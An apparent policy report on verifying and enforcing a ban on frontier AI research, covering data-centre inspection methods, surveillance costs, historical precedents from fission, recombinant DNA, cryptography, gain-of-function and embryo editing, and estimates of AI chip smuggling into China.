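An academic working alone has no on-site auditor and may have no colleagues who know about the project. Scher expects such people to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new approach to AI.

People who want credit for their work would be the easiest to catch, because they would want to publish it. That may include people who break the law on principle. Analysts at the inspection body could search new papers, public code and conference programmes for banned results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. The search would miss researchers who kept their results secret, but their work would be less dangerous because other evaders couldn't use it.

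Researchers whose legal projects come close to banned research could register their plans before they start. A reviewer would compare each plan with the rules, and inspectors could later compare the experiments with the plan. Medical researchers already register clinical trials in a similar way. Registration would mainly prevent honest mistakes, though it would also make it harder for someone to plead ignorance after running an experiment that wasn't in the plan. But reviewers would have to predict what a project will lead to, which scientists themselves often can't do.

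Police could run sting operations against people willing to break the ban. An officer might pretend to be recruiting for a secret project or trying to rent chips illegally, and see who accepts. Police already use stings against drug dealers and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. A sting would miss a group of old friends who trust nobody else, and it might tempt someone who would otherwise have obeyed the law. But fear of stings could make it harder for a real secret project to find staff.

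None of these methods would reliably find a few discreet people testing a new idea on their own computers. In such cases, the ban would have to rely mostly on the threat of punishment and the difficulty of getting enough chips to train a large model.

### Large data centres are easier to check

In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues examined an easier problem than Scher did. They asked whether states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the draft agreement's threshold for banning training, and 10,000 times the amount that was enough to develop about half of the innovations Barnett studied.

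Inspectors would have to check that a company had done the work it declared, that the rules allowed that work, that the declared data centres had done nothing else, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A cheat would exploit whichever of these the inspectors checked worst, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking, each of which could in principle cover all four.

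| Way of checking | What it would observe | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of the code and data each chip uses | Current features are probably insecure |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical measurements | Limited precision |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff choose to report | Staff may be few and loyal |
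| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose a company declares that it used one of its data centres for a month to train a model. Inspectors would pick random stretches of the training, repeat them on computers they trusted, and check whether the results matched. They would also use the data centre's power consumption to estimate how many operations its chips had performed. If the declared training accounted for only 70 percent of those operations, the company would have to explain the rest.

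This method works much better for large projects than for small experiments. Even if inspectors could measure the use of a site with 100,000 chips to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would equal the output of 1,000 chips, which is 125 times the eight that a hidden research group might need. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and network taps might allow checks on some small-scale uses of frontier models, but these methods are among the furthest from being ready.

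Baker and colleagues describe six methods for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They conclude that states could eventually be confident about compliance, with several methods backing one another up. Many of the technologies don't exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined opponent. Replacing four million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could start sooner, but their reliability is unclear. The paper calls the six methods largely independent, but that seems overstated for whistleblowers and interviews, because a state could weaken both at once by selecting very loyal staff.

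They also doubt that inspectors could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They see checking mainly as a way to give governments time to understand new AI systems and prepare defences before the systems spread. If governments needed longer, they could slow chip production and perhaps restrict expensive experiments on algorithms. So even an inspection system designed for large data centres may eventually depend on restricting some research.

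Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A hidden project could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that propose ideas and write the code for experiments. If those systems replaced the human experts, fewer people could report the project. Baker and colleagues expect some would remain, such as managers and the technicians who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a government could remove this behaviour from its own systems.

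Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. There is much more reason for optimism about known companies than about secret state programmes. A company can't easily hide a large training run from inspectors who are allowed into its data centre, but a state with a small, loyal team and a hidden cluster might keep its work secret for years.

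### What the checks would cost

Baker and colleagues would check only projects that use thousands of chips, which leaves ordinary computer users alone. A ban on research would lose much of this protection because so many experiments are small. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, offices where staff can't bring their phones, and AI systems that search people's conversations with models for banned research. AI companies already scan conversations for some kinds of misuse, but to enforce a research ban, inspectors would need proof that the scanning covered virtually everyone.

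A government could abuse such a system. Software that searches conversations for training algorithms could also search them for criticism of the president, and officials could use interviews and searches to harass scientists they dislike. Scher warns that bad actors might use the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could damage harmless research by applying a vague rule too widely. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk because they rely on people who choose to come forward.

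Companies would also worry about theft, particularly if some of the inspectors came from a rival country. Theft would weaken the ban too, because the thief could use a stolen model for secret research. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their tests inside a secure system that reveals only whether the company passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a form of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a training method can be simple enough for an auditor to remember, so no technical system could protect every secret from auditors working inside the company.

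Some checks would also give inspectors direct control. Engineers could design chips that run a model only with approval, which would let whoever gives the approval shut down a country's AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses this power.

Some older ideas went much further than Scher's. In a 2012 article listed in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would use worldwide surveillance to hold back dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 that technology might one day let small groups destroy civilisation, and that preventing this might take surveillance of nearly everyone. He imagined people wearing devices with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor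 for signs of danger, but he did not propose building such a system now.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer responded that global control of AI research would be unwise and very unlikely to work. He argued that many nations would never agree to a ban and that no major power would give up military AI in advance. He also thought that trying to remove one danger could create others, including war, and that more innovation is often the best answer to a technology's risks. He accepted that treaties and sanctions could help against some malicious uses of AI. His criticism is stronger against the surveillance of whole populations than against a rule that mostly affects a few companies and their data centres.

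Supporters of a ban reply that it would hardly change how much power governments have. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that governments already ban chemical weapons and regulate many other things. Nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism, and the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want would also stop governments from building superintelligence. They argue that enforcement needn't be very invasive now, because cutting-edge AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

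This is a good reply to the claim that any ban leads to tyranny, since governments can already forbid dangerous activities. But it is more convincing for a limit on large training runs than for a ban on research. Inspectors can monitor a data centre much as they monitor a uranium plant, without bothering anyone who lives nearby, whereas a search for small experiments could involve reading people's code and conversations. *If Anyone Builds It* also concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. By then, enforcing a ban could require something much closer to the surveillance that Thierer criticised.

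## What happened when other sciences were restricted?

No government has tried to enforce a ban on AI research, so the best evidence on whether scientists would obey one comes from other fields. Since 1939, scientists and governments have restricted parts of physics, biology and cryptography. Some restrictions held for years with few known breaches, but one collapsed within weeks.

### Nuclear fission

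In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Early in 1939, in New York, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing research on chain reactions.

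In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" but later agreed to follow the majority. By early April, the Columbia group had asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, a laboratory in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists had offered support.

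Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact not to publish. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If someone else published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. A news release had wrongly suggested that an American group had already announced the French group's main result.

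Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its estimate of the number of neutrons released in uranium fission on 22 April 1939. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started official research programmes. Leo Szilard had persuaded almost everyone he needed to withhold such results, but the Paris group's refusal defeated his plan.

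The second attempt, in 1940, went much better. Szilard withheld his calculations for a reactor, and Columbia asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that carbon could be used to build a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. In June, however, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't noticed that their work was related to fission. This is an early example of the problem that worries McGinnis, that scientists can't tell which discoveries matter.

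After protests from other physicists, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, a committee of physicists was deciding which American papers on the subject could appear. The government took no part. Two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group submitted to the *Physical Review*, stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Inference (2021). In March 1946, the journal's editor sent 18 withheld papers and letters for publication, according to APS News (2024). By then the government had its own system of nuclear secrecy.

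Weart thinks the silence about carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Other historians are less sure, since one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but the army still preferred heavy water. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

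The physicists restricted only publication and continued the research, which led to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The case is good evidence that scientists can keep results from an enemy for a few years, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up the research.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists stopped some experiments. Time's *Doomsday* compared this with the physicists' appeal of 1939 and found no similar attempt at self-policing between the two.

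The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the result would multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After a colleague phoned in 1971 to object, Berg put that part of the work aside. In July 1974 a committee he led published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal tumour viruses.

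The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume under strict rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says the moratorium was "universally observed". Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 study for a US bioethics commission, also knew of no violations. But both could know only about research that other scientists would hear about. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later admitted they had "somewhat naively" trusted the treaty against biological weapons while the Soviet Union was starting to use the same techniques for weapons.

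The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of protection, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The lowest physical level, P1, required ordinary good practice, and the highest, P4, required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH funded most of the work and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the research but passed none.

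A few scientists broke the guidelines. In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They seem to have misunderstood the rules at first, but about a month before he confirmed his result, one of them, Axel Ullrich, learned that the carrier was uncertified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The laboratory announced its success in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* revealed in September. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure might have pushed Congress to pass a stricter law.

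Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules on purpose. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university's review board was still considering a similar proposal. To avoid review by a second committee, he had promised to cut the DNA into fragments first, which was arguably more dangerous. He used recombinant DNA anyway, without telling the patients. Rumours spread among blood specialists, a scientist at NIH heard them, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Cline lost his position as head of department and several grants.

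Scientists never agreed about the danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. Scientists complied partly because they feared an accident and partly because a scandal could have brought much harsher rules. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) also describes a young field whose members shared a professional ethic and largely depended on public money. NIH then relaxed the rules as experience showed that the danger was small, which made them easier to follow.

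Berg doubts that the same approach would work for later disputes. In 1974 the scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and they reached a decision before a permanent opposition had formed. He thinks economic interests and deep moral disagreements would now make consensus much harder to reach.

### Cryptography

The US government had far less success restricting cryptography, the science of secret codes. It had long classed encryption equipment as munitions, which required an export licence. Until the 1970s, nearly all serious research took place inside intelligence agencies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year, three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical system of this kind.

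In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography research at an international meeting could break export law. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to give his students' talks himself, to protect them from legal risk. MIT delayed sending out the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the matter, then posted copies to thousands of people. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors, but withdrew both within months after the inventors complained publicly. The NSA then tried persuasion, and from 1981 it ran a scheme for reviewing papers that researchers submitted voluntarily. Some researchers took part, but public research continued to grow.

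The government had more success with products. Companies that wanted to sell software abroad generally had to weaken its encryption, often to 40-bit keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, kept its 128-bit version for American customers and exported a 40-bit one. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with around 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

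Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread worldwide over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, since the export rules did not cover printed books. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government removed most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from industry and after several years of lawsuits over whether code is speech.

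The prediction in Reason that scientists will subvert unjust controls fits what happened to the ideas and to free software. But large companies mostly obeyed, and the rules probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years. Because companies complied, some websites still accepted the deliberately weakened codes in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

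British government mathematicians had invented essentially the same methods by the mid-1970s. Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. His agency, GCHQ, kept the work secret until 1997, but the MIT team found the method independently about four years after he did. Strict secrecy inside an organisation can hide a discovery for decades without stopping others from making it.

### Gain-of-function research

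Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial experiments make dangerous germs spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do them partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 two groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and both groups published in 2012. Meanwhile, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year.

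In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded researchers to pause too, but did not require them to. The National Institutes of Health at first stopped 21 projects, then let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals to fund such experiments. Over the next few years, officials sent only a handful of projects through it.

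The best-known alleged breach depended on how the restricted research was defined. The American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance used an NIH grant to fund research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work, but required EcoHealth to report promptly if a modified virus grew much better than the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that some infected mice had become sicker and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away, a charge EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. The details emerged years after the experiment, during the pandemic, through public-records lawsuits and pressure from Congress. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

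In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal funding for up to five years. In July NIH moved to suspend dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that the definition was too broad. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline. Trump also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the earlier pause had barely affected.

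Cook-Deegan reports that the US government did not fund research on in vitro fertilisation for most of the time after 1974. Private clinics carried on with their own money, and Congress's technology office concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct way to influence the work. A funding ban can therefore reduce research while making the remaining work harder to monitor.

### Editing human embryos

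Changes to the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, called germline changes, can pass to later generations. Countries began to prohibit them in people well before anyone could make them reliably. Germany made them a crime, Britain refused to license them, and the American committee on recombinant DNA said it would not consider proposals for them "at present". In 2012 researchers introduced CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise way to edit genes. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo and none expressly allowed it.

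He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used CRISPR on embryos to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells, and twin girls were born in 2018. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but carried no clear criminal penalty. A court later found that his team had forged ethical approval documents. Several American scientists knew or suspected beforehand, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, whom He told about the pregnancy in April 2018. Some objected privately, but none made it public.

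MIT Technology Review broke the story in November 2018, after a reporter found He Jiankui's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The experiment became public quickly because he wanted it known. He had prepared videos to announce the births and soon described the experiment at a conference in Hong Kong. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. A third edited child had been born by then. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

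People can also avoid a ban without breaking it. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy whose mother carried a disease in her mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. Zhang's team had moved her genetic material into a donor's egg. American regulators had not allowed this, so the team transferred the embryo in Mexico, where, Zhang said, "there are no rules".

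Commercial interest in embryo editing is growing too. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million to study whether it could be safe. No scientist is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment, but a workable method has existed for little more than a decade, so the ban has not been tested for long.

### What separates the rules that held

| Case | What scientists were asked to stop | Instrument | Known breaches | Outcome |
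| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | Publishing | Private appeal | French group refused | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Publishing | Physicists' review committee | None known once the committee began | Lasted until government secrecy replaced it |
| Recombinant DNA | Risky experiments | Voluntary pause, then NIH funding rules | None known in the pause, a few under the rules | NIH relaxed the rules as fears faded |
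| Cryptography | Publishing and exporting | Export law, secrecy orders, voluntary review | Widespread for free software, fewer among companies | Government gave up most controls |
| Gain-of-function | Federally funded experiments on three viruses | Funding pause | One disputed case | Review from 2017, new suspension in 2025 |
| Embryo editing | Pregnancies | National laws and guidelines | Three children in China | Most bans remain, and China's is stricter |

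A field with fewer practitioners is easier to restrict, though the number matters less than one might expect. Szilard needed only a few laboratories to cooperate in 1939 and still failed. But Berg benefited from being able to gather much of his field in one conference centre, whereas by the 1990s anyone with a home computer could write or copy encryption software. AI is closer to cryptography, with perhaps tens of thousands of researchers relevant to the frontier.

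Restrictions on research are easier to enforce when the work requires visible equipment or facilities. Dangerous flu experiments need special laboratories, and editing a child's genes takes a fertility clinic and willing parents. Cryptographers needed only an ordinary computer, so their work was easier to hide. Small AI experiments are also easy to hide, but the largest training runs are not.

The two attempts to restrict fission papers give the clearest evidence about agreement within the profession. Both involved the same science and many of the same people, but by the second, in June 1940, France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. AI researchers are much more divided. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more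 powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including some prominent researchers, but no major laboratory announced a pause, whereas Berg's letter came from the people who would otherwise have been doing the experiments.

A profitable technology gives companies a reason to resist the rules. Recombinant DNA had obvious commercial promise in the 1970s, but the biotechnology industry was only beginning, and the guidelines let most of the work go ahead. Encryption became a large business while the controls were still in force, and companies lobbied hard against them. AI is already a much larger business. But companies can also be easier to control than individuals because they have offices and customers to lose, as the export of browsers with weak encryption shows.

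Results spread fastest when they consist of information alone. A programmer can run PGP as soon as it is downloaded, but editing an embryo takes laboratory skill as well as published instructions. Breit could stop American physics papers in 1940 because nearly all the important ones passed through one editor's office. AI researchers post papers and code online themselves, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. In this respect AI methods are almost as hard to contain as encryption, though someone who copies a training method still needs enough chips to use it at scale.

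Most of these comparisons suggest that a ban on AI methods would have trouble for the same reasons as the controls on cryptography, while a limit on large training runs would be more like biosafety rules. But half a dozen attempts can't show which condition matters most, since several usually change together. Two other differences could matter as much. NIH had power over biologists because it paid for their work, and no single funder has that power over AI companies. The successful pauses were also short. The 1974 pause lasted seven months and the voluntary bird flu pause about a year, whereas Scher and colleagues think their agreement might have to last for decades.

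### How far the record can be trusted

Some breaches probably never became known, and even public ones are easy to miss. Cook-Deegan counted two violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines, the ones in San Francisco and Los Angeles. But the Associated Press reported in *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* that a researcher in San Diego also admitted he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus in violation of the guidelines.

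The absence of known breaches of the 1974 moratorium is decent evidence against widespread cheating but weak evidence against one or two cheats. If each secret breach had a 30 percent chance of coming to light, independently of the others, a single breach would have had a 70 percent chance of staying hidden, and five would have had about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of all staying hidden. The 30 percent is only an illustration, and the true chance surely varied from case to case.

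The chance of detection was probably higher for people who wanted recognition. He Jiankui planned a public announcement, Cline's colleagues gossiped about his experiment, and the San Francisco group published its results. Someone who wanted a capability for its own sake would have had no reason to publicise the work. GCHQ's mathematicians broke no rule, but their case shows that a disciplined organisation can keep important research secret for over twenty years.

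There is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember technologies that spread despite efforts to stop them and forget those that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, has collected dozens of possible cases of restraint and argues that it is more common than people think. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered did not produce a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radioactive dust as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas's list also includes a ten-year American military AI programme to develop "machines that think", which ended in the early 1990s when its funding moved to more practical computing.

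Maas argues that historians can misread a government's decision to drop a technology because of its risks. People may later assume that the technology could never have worked, and conclude that the government would have raced to develop it if it could. He also points out that some restraint leaves no public record.

But many items on the list have little to do with restraint in the ordinary sense. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and the American AI programme had disappointed its funders. Maas also includes delays caused by bureaucratic infighting, and English sawmills that investors avoided because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He accepts that the motives are often hard to separate. Some examples are also historically doubtful. Japan's shoguns are listed as having banned firearms for 250 years, but they restricted guns without ever giving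 them up.

The list is even weaker as evidence about evasion. In many cases, a government cancelled its own project, so nobody had to be caught or punished. Private researchers had little reason to build a giant bomb or a nuclear aircraft in secret. There is also no matching list of technologies that governments tried to stop and couldn't, so the cases can show that restraint happens but not how often it succeeds when governments try it. The cases also don't contradict Sotala and Yampolskiy's point that humanity has never permanently given up a general, multi-use technology. Maas says that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier elsewhere, such as a long and uncertain path with no profitable products along the way. He concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic.

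A ban may also seem to work because scientists lack a good method or because few people want what it forbids. The bans on germline changes seemed to work for decades, but scientists had no good method for most of that time, and He Jiankui broke the Chinese rule about six years after CRISPR arrived. Human cloning is harder to interpret. Many countries ban it, and nobody has produced a credible claim of a cloned baby since scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human may well be possible. But few people want a cloned child, and Cook-Deegan, writing weeks after Dolly's announcement, could see no pressing need for the technology.

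## How far have existing AI controls been evaded?

No country seems to have banned AI research, so the nearest evidence comes from rules on chips and models. The most important case is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department first restricted these sales in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the restrictions. Nvidia then designed another compliant chip, the H20, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China before the government restricted it too in April 2025. Those sales were legal, but there was also a lot of smuggling.

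### How many chips smugglers brought in

The best public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer B200 chip counts as more than two H100s. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly what xAI had at the time.

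China's lawful supply by then, including chips it made itself, was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's statement that the nearly 300,000 in public smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of that supply. So for every 100 H100-equivalents that China got lawfully, smugglers brought in about 55, with a range of 24 to 133.

Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first calculation starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 percent of these come from two cases, one involving employees of Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then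 scaled up the result to include smuggling that nobody has noticed, assuming that the known cases are about a quarter of all smuggling.

That last assumption matters most and has the least evidence. The 25 percent estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent.

The second calculation is based on the number of sellers inside China. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's yearly sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

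| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from missing chips | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

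The agreement between the estimates is less impressive than the table suggests. The ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one estimate were wrong by a factor of three. The estimates also share a source, the think tank CNAS (2025), which made the first one partly by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI took much of its second calculation from CNAS.

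Customs records are more independent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be around 180,000 H100-equivalents, though countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much less in the documents it searched: 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are almost certainly too low.

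Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China. Smuggling may have been the country's main source of chips or a secondary one, depending on how much went undetected.

### The main prosecutions

American prosecutors had brought at least five cases over Nvidia equipment allegedly sent to China by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In the largest, they charged a senior vice president of Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor in March 2026. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the three allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million went to China. The indictment accuses them of forging documents and deceiving auditors. Super Micro says it cooperated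 with the investigation, and prosecutors haven't charged the company.

Smaller cases are more typical. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes how prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through a front company. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports. If each server held the usual eight chips, the shipment would have had the computing power of about 3,500 H100s, more than 200 times what the draft agreement of 2025 would let anyone keep outside monitored sites.

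Most of the accused haven't been tried, so these are still allegations. If they are true, governments can't rely entirely on companies to police their own staff, since some of the accused worked for the manufacturers. Enforcement can also be slow. Authorities investigated Megaspeed for more than two years before the government blacklisted it in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

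### Sales that Washington allowed

American export policy loosened while prosecutors pursued these cases. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Justice Department revealed another smuggling case the same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a company could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers.

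Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that by the end of May 2026, the US government had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to ship to China. Export rules give the H200 the same performance rating as the H100, so the approvals covered more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

Far fewer chips arrived. In July a Commerce official said shipments had started but were very few. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was limiting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. So the Chinese government was holding up nearly as much compute as smugglers had probably brought in by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed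 chips to Chinese customers in the three months to late October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and didn't explain why.

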